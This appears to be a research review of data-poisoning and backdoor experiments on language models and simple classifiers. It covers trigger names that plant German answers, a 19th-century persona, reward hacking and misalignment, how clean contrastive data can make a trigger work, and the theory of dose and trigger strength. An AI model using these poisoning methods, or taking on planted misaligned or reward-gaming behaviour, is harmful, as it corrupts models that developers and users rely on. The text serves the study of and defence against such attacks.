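The tested doses are too far apart to establish a sudden jump. The dose grows 2.5-fold between 100 and 250 lists, and an ordinary S-shaped curve can rise from low to high within that range. In the fine-grained test of a LoRA adapter, most of the rise occurred over a 1.5-fold increase in dose. If Vir and Bhatnagar had tested doses between 100 and 250 in steps of 10 lists, they might have found an equally gradual rise. They also don't report repeating the runs with new seeds.

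There are also reasons to doubt the 94%. The judge was a small sentence-similarity model, and a reply that accepts a false claim can share most of its words with one that rejects it. Training on numbers also seems to have damaged the models in general, since reasoning scores fell by about 25% in both the poisoned and control students. The definition of the breaking point compares a student with the original GPT-2 rather than with a control student trained on as many lists, so it doesn't separate this damage from the transferred trait.

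If 250 lists, or 5,000 numbers, made a student as sycophantic as its teacher, the transfer would also be remarkably complete. The owl and cat experiments with larger models used 10,000 to 30,000 lists. GPT-2 may be easier to change, but the result needs to be repeated in another model before anyone treats 250 lists as a threshold.

### A triggered political lean

In *Attackers can subliminally implant a backdoor at low sample count without prompt access*, Shenoy (2026) varied the amount of poisoned data used to plant a triggered preference. According to Clarke and colleagues, the preference was a political bias in Qwen3.5-9B, and the trigger was a particular opening of the model's own answer, not part of the user's prompt. Shenoy poisoned between 100 and 4,000 examples (0.5% to 20%) in a fixed set of 20,000. The effect didn't increase linearly with the poisoned fraction.

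A non-linear response doesn't necessarily have a threshold. It could rise quickly and then flatten, or stay near zero before climbing. The dataset size stayed fixed, so the number and fraction of poisoned examples rose together, and the result can't show which one the effect depends on.

### A quarter of clean data

An always-on preference can be much easier to dilute. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) mixed lists from a biased teacher with lists from an unbiased one. Clarke and colleagues report that the transfer nearly disappeared when 25% of the data came from the unbiased teacher.

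The lower poison count is unlikely to explain this loss, because replacing a quarter of the lists should matter little unless the full dataset was barely large enough. A better explanation is that the clean lists counteract the poisoned ones, but a simple version of this idea predicts a much smaller loss.

Suppose the student learns the teacher's vector at a strength c. Lists from the biased teacher fit best at c = 1 and lists from the unbiased teacher at c = 0. If the misfit grows with the square of the distance from these values, the average loss with a poisoned fraction f is

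f(c − 1)² + (1 − f)c²,

which is lowest at c = f. With 75% of the data poisoned, the student should therefore learn the vector at three quarters of its full strength. If the undiluted poison would have raised the rate of naming owls from 5% to 60%, and the log-odds rise in proportion to c, the diluted poison should still raise it to 39%. Either the stated preference depends very steeply on the strength of the vector, or clean lists do more harm to the transfer than this averaging allows.

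The fraction needed also depends on the kind of poison. Draganov and colleagues planted a liking for Catholicism with ordinary text instead of numbers, and a poisoned fraction of 40% was enough, while 75% hardly worked for the number lists. At 40%, 2,000 and 4,000 poisoned examples worked equally well, but that result alone could also mean that the effect had already levelled off at 2,000. Draganov and colleagues conclude from several mixtures, not just these two, that the fraction decides the outcome.

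### Whether clean data pushes back

One reader of *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, a blog post by Draganov and colleagues, suggested that its result differs from the 250-document result because the latter used a trigger. Each clean example would slightly weaken a preference that the model always expresses, but not one that it expresses only when triggered.

The explanation fits much of the evidence. Using 25% clean data nearly stopped number lists from passing on an always-on preference, whereas Shenoy planted a triggered one with at least 80% of the data clean. In the German experiment, adding clean lists even strengthened the triggered behaviour. But these experiments used different models, targets and tests, and any of those differences could account for the contrast.

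The absence of a trigger may matter less than how much of the clean data has the same form as the poison. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted in pretraining had no trigger, yet they still followed the number of poisoned tokens, probably because too little of the clean web text compared the brands to counteract them. In the number experiments, every clean list is an example of the same task that carries the poison, so it shows how a model without the preference continues a list, even though it never mentions owls.

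Clarke and colleagues came close to a direct test when they removed the names from all the examples, poisoned and clean, in nine settings of their German experiment. Without the trigger name, Michael, the rate of German answers was 0% in every setting, including some where it had been above 90%. But some of the nine datasets contained no clean lists, so push-back from them can't explain why the preference didn't appear there. Because the rate was 0% throughout, the results also can't show whether the preference would have depended on the number of poisoned examples or their fraction of the dataset.

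A proper test would plant one target in one model, with and without a trigger, on the same grid of doses. The clean examples would have the same form as the poison in both cases. The table gives a minimal grid and the results the push-back explanation predicts, assuming every dose is below the point where the curve levels off.

| Poison count | Clean examples | Poisoned fraction of examples | Always-on preference | Triggered preference |
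|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 40% | Strong | Weak |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | Weak | Weak |
| 4,000 | 6,000 | 40% | Strong | Strong |
| 4,000 | 36,000 | 10% | Weak | Strong |

The first and last rows are the most informative because the predictions for the two preferences are opposite there. If both preferences followed the count, or both followed the fraction, the explanation would be wrong for that target. The always-on preference would also need a separate clean control for each dataset size.

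The length of training also needs care. With the same number of epochs, the largest dataset gets 16 times as many training steps as the smallest. Giving every run the same number of steps instead makes exposures to poisoned examples proportional to the poisoned fraction, so the fraction would look decisive even if only the number of exposures mattered. Running the grid both ways would separate the effect of the fraction from that of the number of exposures.

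## When adding clean data makes the planted behaviour appear

The predictions in that table assume that clean examples either weaken a planted behaviour or leave it unchanged. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean examples can also make the behaviour appear when the poisoned examples alone don't produce it. The name comes from homeopathy, a pseudoscience in which diluting a remedy supposedly makes it stronger.

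### The same 5,000 lists, with and without clean ones

The main experiment used number lists like those that passed on the liking for owls. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its system prompt told it to answer only in German, and it continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The same model without the German instruction wrote the clean lists, for users with other names or no name. None of the lists contained German words. The students were fresh copies of Qwen3-8B, trained for ten epochs and then given everyday prompts, such as a request for a short story.

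Students trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. Students trained on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt contained the name Michael, and never if it didn't.

In a second design, every training set had 30,000 lists and only the poisoned fraction varied. The rate of German answers to Michael was 0% with no poison, peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned, and fell back to 0% when all of them were poisoned. The height and position of this peak are uncertain. In an independent set of runs, the rate was 36.7% with 30% poisoned and peaked at 46.0% with 35% poisoned.

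The effect also appeared in a model other than Qwen and with languages other than German. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model from Google, rose from 0% to 98.7% as the team added clean lists to 15,000 poisoned ones. Teachers that answered in Spanish or French produced the same rise and fall in Qwen3-8B, with lower peaks of 27.3% and 32.7%.

The owl version is closer to a planted preference. With 10,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the trigger name raised the rate of naming owls by 0.4 percentage points more than other names did. With 15,000, 45,000 and 100,000 clean lists added, the difference grew to 17.9, 37.1 and 49.8 points.

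### Checking that extra training isn't the cause

Because the number of epochs was fixed, adding 100,000 clean lists also lengthened training from about 390 steps to 8,210. But training on the poisoned lists alone for that many steps still produced German in 0% of answers to Michael. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists for 7,820 steps produced it in at most 4.0%, and about as often for names that never appeared in training.

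Clarke and colleagues didn't repeat this control for the intermediate mixtures. But the control is unnecessary in the design with 30,000 lists, since every run there, including those with only poisoned lists, took about 2,350 steps.

The same experiment also helps answer the earlier question of whether several passes over a few poisoned examples work as well as one pass over many. For this behaviour, the two had almost the same effect when the number of training steps was matched. Students that trained once on 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists answered Michael in German 84.0% of the time. Students that trained ten times on a tenth as many lists did so 72.0% of the time in one set of runs and 76.7% in another.

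### Birds, reward hacking and digits

Number lists are unusual data, so the team looked for the effect in three other settings. The table compares the poison alone with one of the most effective mixtures. The last column gives the rate for that mixture when the trigger was absent.

| Experiment | Poison alone | Mixture | Rate with trigger, poison alone | Rate with trigger, mixture | Rate without trigger, mixture |
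|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German answers, Qwen3-8B | 5,000 | 5,000 + 100,000 clean | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona, Qwen3-8B | 600 | 600 + 20,000 clean | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Misaligned answers, Qwen3-8B | 970 | 194 + 776 clean | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits misread as 7 | 500 | 500 + 9,000 clean | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

The second experiment used bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4.1 to answer with the book's outdated names made it adopt a broad 19th-century persona. In the new version, Michael asks for a bird and gets an outdated name, while James and Alice get names from the book that are still in use. A judge model, which proved lenient, then decided whether answers to general questions sounded like the 19th century. Adding up to 1,000 clean examples made no visible difference, but the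 rate of 19th-century answers began to rise at 3,000.

The bird names came directly from a book, so this version doesn't depend on a teacher that shares the student's starting point. A control run kept the total number of examples and steps the same but used only 100 poisoned examples. In Gemma, the persona appeared in 7.7% of answers to Michael with 100 poisoned examples, compared with 77.3% with 600.

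The reward-hacking experiment is the most relevant to safety and has the weakest result. In its poisoned examples, the assistant gamed the stated scoring rule on harmless tasks. Each example included an inoculation prompt, which is a system prompt that openly asks for such behaviour so that the model will associate the behaviour with the request. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary system prompt.

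The test measured how often the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Under the inoculation prompt, the untrained model did so 4.3% of the time. The rate reached 15.7% after training on each of two mixtures, with 20% and 27% of the examples poisoned. A prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but never appeared in training raised the rate to about 10%. The increase is modest, and each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run. Choosing the best checkpoint by itself added about one percentage point in students trained only on clean data. All runs had 970 examples and the same number of steps, so longer training can't explain the increase.

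In the last experiment, a small network that could already read handwritten digits trained on digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7, and on ordinary 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with correct labels. The team tested whether the patch would make the network misread 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which never carried it in training. The patch rarely did so until the team added unpatched digits 0 to 4 with correct labels to the training data. Adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the misreading rate to 6.2%.

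The number of training steps was also fixed here, so adding clean digits reduced how often the network trained on each poisoned digit. That fell from about 38 times with no added clean digits to about 8 times with 9,000 of them, yet the trigger became six times as effective.

In the digit experiment, the network trained only on the original poisoned set classified almost every patched digit from 0 to 4 as a 7, but also 83.5% of the unpatched ones. It had learned to label these digits as 7s with or without a patch. Once clean digits were added, that rule no longer fit the data, so the network learned to associate the label with the patch instead, and it applied this new rule to other digits too.

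### Clean data that supplies a contrast

On this explanation, clean data should help most when it is contrastive. The team tested this by replacing the clean examples with other kinds.

| Clean data mixed with the reward-hacking examples (20% poisoned) | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 9.7% |
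| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| Maths word problems | 6.0% |
| None, all examples poisoned | 6.7% |

General instructions seem to have helped a little, probably because the reward-hacking tasks were themselves varied requests for poems, definitions and code. In the German experiment, where every poisoned example was a list of numbers, general instructions without clean lists gave 0% in every run. They also had no effect in the bird experiment.

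Among the bird datasets, clean examples with the modern names of the same birds made the persona appear most often. With 200 poisoned and 4,800 of these clean examples, Qwen3-8B expressed the persona in 60.1% of its answers to Michael, and in 77.5% after the team corrected mistakes in the list of names. With clean examples about other birds, the rate was around 40%.

Unrelated data doesn't prevent the planted behaviour as long as some contrastive data remains. With 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 clean lists, the German rate was 33.6%. When general instructions replaced half of the clean lists, the rate fell to 28.4% if the model itself supplied the answers and to 10.4% if the answers came from the instruction dataset.

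The result also depends on which model writes the clean lists. In a further experiment, Clarke and colleagues first trained the teacher to be misaligned for users called Michael. The highest rate of misaligned answers to Michael was 74.6% when that teacher also wrote the clean lists, for other users, and 33.6% when the original model wrote them. Lists from the original model presumably also differ from the poison in ways unrelated to the trigger, which would make the trigger less clear as the difference between the two.

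The contrast also depends on the trigger, since the German rate was 0% whenever the team removed the names.

### A formula for the effect

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the idea with ridge regression, a form of least-squares fitting that penalises large coefficients. A student could attribute the trait in the poisoned examples to the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, or to the trigger. Let T be the part it attributes to the task and L the part it attributes to the trigger, where 1 is the teacher's full trait. Leaving out random noise, the student chooses T and L to minimise

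n_p(1 − T − L)² + q·n_c·T² + a·T² + c·L².

- n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones.
- q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger.
- a is the penalty for attributing the trait to the task. It is measured in examples, so a = 50 has the same effect as 50 extra examples that contain the task but not the trait.
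- c is the corresponding penalty for attributing the trait to the trigger.

The first term is the misfit on the poisoned examples. The second is the misfit on the clean examples. These contain the task without the trait, so they count against T but not L. The last two terms keep the student close to the original model.

The penalty c is much larger than a because the trigger is a weak feature, only a name in a longer prompt. The model needs a large coefficient to explain the trait through a weak feature, and ridge regression penalises large coefficients heavily. When all the training data is poisoned, attributing the trait to the task therefore incurs a smaller penalty.

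Write r for the part of the trait that the student leaves unexplained, so that r = 1 − T − L. At the minimum, both derivatives are zero, which gives

c·L = n_p·r and (a + q·n_c)·T = n_p·r.

Solving these for r and T in terms of L and substituting them into L + r + T = 1 gives

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Under the model's assumptions, a request for a short story can contain the trigger but not the number task. The student's answer to such a request therefore depends only on L, no matter how large T is.

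The table shows this calculation for 5,000 poisoned examples, with q = 1 and the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500.

| Clean examples | Attributed to the task (T) | Attributed to the trigger (L) | Unexplained (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.23 |

Without clean data, the student fits the poisoned data almost perfectly, but not mainly by learning to respond to the trigger. With 100,000 clean examples, it fits the poisoned data less well, but almost everything it has learned is tied to the trigger. More clean data would make little difference, because L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 here.

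Measurements of two students' activations agree with this account. At a late layer, the teacher's German instruction shifts the original model's activations by a distance of 736. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone moved a student's activations 100 in that direction for prompts with the name Michael and 51 for other names. That student answered nobody in German, so no test of its answers would have found this slight, general shift towards German. Training on the mixture moved a student's activations 600 in the same direction for Michael and hardly at all for other names.

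### Where the peak should be

For a training set of fixed size N with a poisoned fraction x, the formula produces a rise and fall. If a is small enough to ignore, L is highest where

1/x + 1/(q(1 − x))

is lowest, which is at x = √q / (1 + √q). With q = 1 the peak is at one half. With q = 0.25 it moves down to one third, because less similar clean examples provide less contrast each and the mixture needs more of them.

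The observed peak at 30% would correspond to a q of about 0.18, and the one at 35% to about 0.29. Both values of q seem too low, since the clean lists answered the same kind of prompt with another name or none. The mismatch matters little in this experiment because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. For 30,000 examples with q = 1, L is 0.83 at 50% and 0.81 at 30%, and training runs vary by far more than that.

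The bird experiment is harder to reconcile. With 5,000 total examples, the persona rate in Gemma was highest when 8% and 15% of them were poisoned, and in both models it was below 5% when 60% or more were poisoned. A peak at such a low poisoned share requires a q of roughly 0.01 to 0.03. The clean examples named different birds, but the requests were the same, so a value that small is hard to justify.

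One result contradicts the formula whatever constants are used. Under the formula, more examples of both kinds should always raise L, but with the misaligned teacher, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists gave a rate of 70%, while 150,000 of each gave 26%. Clarke and colleagues point this out and treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis. The regression explains why clean data can help the planted behaviour appear, but it doesn't predict the best dose.

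Other models produce falling curves for different reasons. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a ridge model in which a larger poisoned fraction strengthens the response to a weak trigger but can weaken the response to a strong one.

### The smallest dose that works

Even with plenty of contrast, too little poison has no effect. The table shows the German rate in Qwen3-8B with 100,000 clean lists, alongside L, calculated with the same constants as before.

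| Poisoned lists | German answers to Michael | L |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0% | 0.21 |
| 500 | 18.0% | 0.25 |
| 650 | 32.7% | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 70.0% | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 72.0% | 0.76 |

The formula has no threshold, since L rises smoothly from 0.21 to 0.25 while the rate jumps from 0% to 18%. The jump could be another case of a model acquiring a leaning before its answers show it.

The threshold of about 500 lists is also less precise than it appears in the table. Three of the team's comparisons include the setting with 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, and the average of the runs' highest rates was 21% in one comparison, 10% in another and 3% in the third. The threshold does not carry over to other behaviours either, since about 200 poisoned examples were enough in the reward-hacking and bird experiments.

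The poisoned fraction doesn't determine the threshold either. In Gemma, two training sets were both 2.5% poisoned, but 750 poisoned lists in a set of 30,000 gave 0%, while 2,500 in a set of 100,000 gave 92% in a single run.

Batch size seems to matter. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, all nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 stayed at 0%. With batches of 128, one of three runs reached 30%, and with batches of 256, two of three reached 24%. A batch of about 201 lists contains one poisoned list on average, so the behaviour began to appear at roughly one poisoned list per batch.

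Wang, Yang and colleagues found the reverse for code summaries, where larger batches weakened the attack. One possible reason is that the name Michael is a subtle cue, and a batch with both kinds of list shows the model the contrast within a single step. Another is that the team appears to have kept the learning rate it had chosen for batches of 128, which may be too high for small, noisy batches.

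Adding clean data also reduces the number of poisoned lists per batch, so it can eventually weaken the planted behaviour. With 500 poisoned lists and batches of 128, the highest rates of the planted behaviour in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, and 0% and 2% with 200,000. The digit classifier showed a similar decline with only 50 poisoned digits.

The planted behaviour can still appear when batches average fewer than one poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned and 400,000 clean lists, batches averaged 0.48 poisoned lists, and the highest rates were still between 42% and 62%. The most diluted bird mixture averaged 0.47 per batch and had the highest rate of its series.

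### A threshold for the whole mixture

In Qwen3-8B, about 500 poisoned lists were enough to make the planted preference appear when the training set also contained 100,000 clean lists. Without any clean lists, even 100,000 poisoned ones weren't enough, so the clean data alone lowered the threshold by a factor of more than 200. A threshold given as a number of poisoned examples therefore has to come with a description of the rest of the training set, including how similar the clean examples are to the poison.

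Testing a suspicious batch of data by itself can give false reassurance. A developer who fine-tuned a model on only the 5,000 lists for Michael would see no planted behaviour, put the lists back among the clean ones, and create the behaviour by training on the mixture.

A researcher could make the same mistake by starting with the highest dose to check that the poison works. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the model expresses the preference 0% of the time at that dose, so the researcher might never test the 30% mixture. An expression threshold also describes only half of a curve that rises and then falls, because the rate drops back below the chosen level at a higher dose.

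Clarke and colleagues suggest that this could happen without an attacker. Some developers train one model on the outputs of several specialised models. If one of the specialised models had an unwanted trait, its outputs would act as the poison, its subject area as the trigger and the other models' outputs as the contrasting clean data. They propose stripping the outputs of templates or tags that identify their source before mixing them, but haven't tested this.

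### When the poison works alone

Clean data isn't always necessary. In Gemma, poisoned lists alone began to produce the planted behaviour at about 50,000 examples, where the highest rate averaged 26%. That average rose to 76% at 100,000 examples and 100% at 200,000. In every case, the behaviour appeared only for Michael. The formula can't account for this, because without clean data L never exceeds a/(a + c), which is 0.03 with the values above.

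How the team attached the trigger also mattered. When the teacher wrote its German-influenced lists for prompts without a name and the team added "Michael" to those prompts afterwards, 30,000 poisoned lists alone made Qwen3-8B answer prompts with that name in German 28% to 70% of the time. The formula doesn't distinguish this case from the original one.

The team found no such effect with poison that states the trait more openly. A dataset of risky financial advice made Qwen3-8B misaligned on all kinds of prompts without any clean data. This experiment comes close to the test proposed above for whether clean data counteracts the poison, because it used the same poison with and without a trigger.

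| 1,500 poisoned examples | Clean examples | Misaligned with the trigger | Misaligned without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0 | – | 19–25% |
| No trigger | 30,000 | – | 3–6% |
| Trigger | 30,000 | 49–54% | 3–5% |

The original model's rate was 4.8%, so adding 30,000 ordinary instructions removed the always-on behaviour completely but left the triggered behaviour strong, as the push-back explanation predicts. The trigger in this comparison was a system prompt with an instruction to be malicious, which may have raised the rate by itself. But a meaningless tag also worked as a trigger, producing 39–44% misaligned answers after training on 6,000 poisoned examples. Each row of the table comes from only two runs, and the clean data was general instructions rather than contrastive examples.

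The same narrowing occurs in larger models. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat. Models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt requiring code-formatted answers, the rate was 22.3% for models trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for those trained on 90%. A developer who used only the standard questions would have found no threshold in that range, even though the rate under the coding prompt had nearly levelled off at 20% insecure code.

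Those averages don't show that misalignment on some individual questions, such as one that offers to grant the model a wish, peaked at an intermediate fraction and then declined. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three fractions to check this, and the confidence intervals for the peak and trough didn't overlap. They don't explain the declines, and having eight questions to choose from made a striking curve somewhat easier to find.

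The evidence that poison sometimes works only when clean data is added comes from much smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and from the digit classifier. This need for clean data may depend on how weakly those models respond to the poison alone. In Qwen3-8B, 10,000 owl lists alone had almost no effect, whereas similar numbers of lists were enough to pass on a preference for owls or cats in other models.

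The result also depends on the training method. Nearly all the language-model experiments used LoRA with an adaptive optimiser. With plain gradient descent, Gemma never learned to answer Michael in German. In the bird experiment with the same method, the persona rate was about 9% for Michael and 10% for other prompts, so the model didn't connect the persona with the name.

Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models. Pretraining data would contain huge amounts of clean text, but little of it might be similar enough to the poison to provide a contrast. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia to switch to German using just four batches of pure poison, so that behaviour didn't require clean text in the same batches. However, the poison contained actual German, and the model had already trained on a great deal of ordinary text.

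## Simple classifiers whose threshold can be calculated

Clarke and colleagues chose the constants in their regression formula for illustration, so the formula doesn't predict how much poison a particular trigger needs. For the simpler problem of sorting inputs into two classes, theorists can calculate that amount from the properties of the data and the trigger. Their results depend on the trigger's strength, which experiments on language models rarely vary on its own.

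### Two classes and a trigger

Seddik and Seddik study inputs that are lists of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. Each input belongs to a source class or a target class. In the simplest version of their problem, the two class averages lie a distance S on either side of a midpoint, and the inputs in each class scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. With S = 1.5, the best possible classifier is right 93% of the time.

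An attacker takes a fraction π of the source-class examples, adds a trigger to them and changes their labels to the target class. The trigger is a shift of length α in a fixed direction, perpendicular to the line between the class averages. The source class makes up half of the data, so π/2 of all examples are poisoned. The success rate is the share of new source-class inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. For a clean model this is about 7%, its ordinary error rate.

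### Why a learned feature needs less poison

A linear model multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The poison gives the trigger's direction a weight roughly proportional to πα, because π determines how many examples change that weight and α determines how much each one changes it. Adding the trigger to an input moves it a distance α in that direction, which shifts the score by α times the weight, an amount roughly proportional to πα².

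The second model adds a feature equal to the square of how far an input extends in a particular direction. If this direction matches the trigger's, the feature is about α² for a poisoned example, so the poison gives it a coefficient proportional to πα². The feature is also about α² for a triggered input, so the trigger shifts the score by an amount proportional to πα⁴.

For small π and large α, the success rates approach

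linear model: Φ(−S + (2S + 1/S) × πα² / (πα² + 2))

feature learning: Φ(−S + (2S + 1/S) × πα⁴ / (πα⁴ + 4)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A success rate of 50% requires the expression in the outer brackets to be zero. With S = 1.5, this happens at πα² = 1.38 in the linear model and at πα⁴ = 2.77 with feature learning.

| Trigger strength α | π for 50% success, linear model | π for 50% success, feature learning |
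|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5% | 0.44% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.028% |
| 20 | 0.35% | 0.0017% |

Doubling the strength of the trigger cuts the required π to a quarter in the linear model and to a sixteenth in the feature-learning model. Seddik and Seddik also calculate the success rates without the approximation. At α = 5, the feature-learning model passes a 50% success rate at roughly a tenth of the poisoned fraction the linear model needs.

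Feature learning gave a smaller advantage when both models were trained on 10,000 artificial examples. With α = 5 and π = 1%, the success rate was 70% with feature learning and 33% with the linear model. The linear model needed about five times as large a π to reach a similar rate, 74% at π = 5%. The gap was much larger on data imitating handwritten 3s and 8s, where the rates were 97% and 15% for α = 1 and π = 1%. But on that data the feature-learning model was also more accurate on clean inputs (97% against 85%), although the theory predicts equal accuracy, so some of the gap in success rates may have another cause.

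The calculation assumes that the learned feature points exactly in the best direction for detecting the trigger. In one setting where Seddik and Seddik let training choose the direction, its overlap with the best direction was 0.95 for a trigger of strength 4 and 0.64 for a trigger of strength 16. A partial overlap can still be enough for the πα⁴ effect to dominate, especially when π is small.

The trigger detector also depends on clean source-class examples. In the exact solution, its coefficient contains a factor of (1 − π)², so the coefficient is zero when all the source-class examples are poisoned. Every label in the training set is then the target class, and the model can fit the data without using the trigger. Something similar happened in the digit experiment, where the network labelled most unpatched digits as 7s until the team added unpatched digits with correct labels.

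### A fixed fraction, not a fixed count

Neither formula includes the size of the dataset. The theory therefore predicts that, for a given trigger, the required poisoned fraction stays constant as the dataset grows, so ten times as much clean data would require ten times as many poisoned examples.

Seddik and Seddik nevertheless present their result as the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant poison count in language models. In their theory, the count stays constant only if the trigger gets stronger as the dataset grows, in proportion to the fourth root of the dataset's size with feature learning and to the square root in a linear model. The largest model in the 250-document experiment trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest, so it would have needed a trigger 2.2 times as strong with feature learning, or 4.7 times as strong in a linear model. However, the trigger was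 the same short tag for every model. Larger models may respond more strongly to the same tag, which would have a similar effect to raising α, but the theory doesn't include this effect of model size. It therefore helps explain why the required fraction of poisoned data falls as datasets grow, but not why the count stays constant.

The formulas also predict a gentler dose-response curve than some language models show. With S = 1.5, raising the success rate from 50% to 90% takes 4.5 times as much poison. In the fine-grained test of a LoRA adapter, going from 19 to 23 poisoned examples was enough. The curve is steeper when the classes are further apart, but at S = 3, where a clean classifier is right 99.9% of the time, the factor is still 2.3.

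### When a stronger trigger or more poison backfires

Seddik and Seddik use the same trigger strength in training and testing. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* keeps the test trigger's strength fixed and varies only the training trigger's strength. This setup could describe a road-sign sticker, whose size is limited in the real world but not in the training images.

Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the poisoned examples come from the −1 class but carry the label +1. If the class signal contributes a score of −h to such an example, the trigger has to contribute about 1 + h to bring the total to 1. With a strong training trigger, the model can achieve this with a weight of only (1 + h)/α on the trigger's direction. A test trigger of fixed strength t then produces a total score of

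t(1 + h)/α − h,

which approaches −h as α grows, so the attack stops working. A very weak training trigger fails too, because it leaves almost no weight on its direction. The success rate therefore peaks at an intermediate strength.

The next table gives the weight on the trigger's direction in the paper's least-squares model when the model's three data-dependent constants are all 1. Here the poisoned fraction is a share of all examples.

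| Training trigger α | 5% poisoned | 20% poisoned | 40% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.137 | 0.133 |
| 30 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.046 |

More poison greatly increases the weight when the trigger is weak and slightly reduces it when the trigger is strong. The weight falls in the second case because the mislabelled examples also weaken the class signal h, so the trigger needs less weight to overcome it.

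A smaller weight doesn't necessarily lower the success rate, because a weaker class signal also makes triggered inputs easier to misclassify. At α = 10, raising the poisoned fraction from 20% to 40% lowers the weight from 0.137 to 0.133, but it also lowers h from 0.44 to 0.37. With a test trigger of strength 3, the average score of a triggered input then rises from −0.03 to +0.03, so the classifier puts most of these inputs in the wrong class. The theory clearly explains why a stronger training trigger can backfire, but it gives much less reason to expect that more poison would.

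In ResNet-18, a standard image network, the success rate also rose and then fell as the training trigger got stronger. The team trained the network to distinguish aeroplanes from cars, with 5% of the data poisoned, and averaged the results over 25 runs.

The direction of the trigger mattered too. The attack on ResNet-18 worked best in directions where the clean images varied little. Seddik and Seddik write that high-variance directions make an attack easier, but their own formula implies the reverse, consistent with the ResNet-18 result.

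### When one example is enough

A single poisoned example can be enough when the clean data doesn't vary at all in the trigger's direction, as with a pixel that is black in every image. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*.

In the proof for a linear classifier, training minimises half the squared length of the weight vector plus C times the sum of the errors, where C is a constant. If the poisoned example has length r in the unused direction, it pushes the weight in that direction towards Cr, which would give the example a score of Cr². Clean examples have no component in that direction, so they don't affect this weight. The poisoned example therefore reaches the required score of 1 if r is greater than 1/√C, however many clean examples there are. The classifier's predictions on clean inputs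 don't change.

This independence from the amount of clean data relies on adding up the errors. If training averaged them over n examples and kept the same penalty on large weights, r would have to exceed √(n/C), so a trigger would again need to grow with the square root of the dataset size, as in Seddik and Seddik's linear model. Language-model training doesn't match either version exactly. It is closer to the sum in one respect, because a poisoned document in a batch of a given size contributes to one step, and that step doesn't automatically get smaller when the dataset grows. This may be partly why the number of poisoned documents predicts the results so well.

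When the clean data uses every direction, one example can still be enough for a linear classifier under stricter conditions:

- Every clean input has a length of at most R, and the model's outputs stay between −B and B.
- The attacker knows R, B, C, the number of training examples n and the training method, but doesn't need to know any individual clean example.
- The poisoned example is nearly at right angles to every clean input, so that the cosine of the angle between them is below a small number τ. A random direction usually satisfies this if inputs have many dimensions.
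- The length of the poisoned example exceeds ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).
- The test trigger is B times the poisoned example.

The required length grows with n because each clean example can slightly offset the poisoned example's effect. For Spambase, a dataset of emails with 57 features each and about 2,000 training examples, the guarantee requires a length of roughly 1,100 times R if we allow a 1% chance of failure. In the experiments, a poisoned example of length R or less was enough. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the clean examples push the classifier in the same direction, so it can greatly overestimate the length an attack needs.

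Peinemann and colleagues extend the proof to neural networks without bias terms (constants added at each layer). The proof requires wide layers, weights that stay close to their random starting values, and an attacker who knows how quickly the output can change near the poisoned example. In tests on five classification datasets, one poisoned example was enough to control the classification of every triggered input, sometimes with a modest loss of accuracy on clean inputs. They didn't study whether a filter would detect the example.

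### From classifiers to language models

The trade-off between dose and trigger strength probably applies to language models too. At the same 3% dose, Llama-3-8B responded far more to an out-of-place command word than to "please". A threshold measured with one trigger may therefore be much too high or too low for another. The formulas can't correct for this yet, because there is no established way to measure a phrase's α. One candidate is how far the phrase shifts a model's activations, but that distance would change during training.

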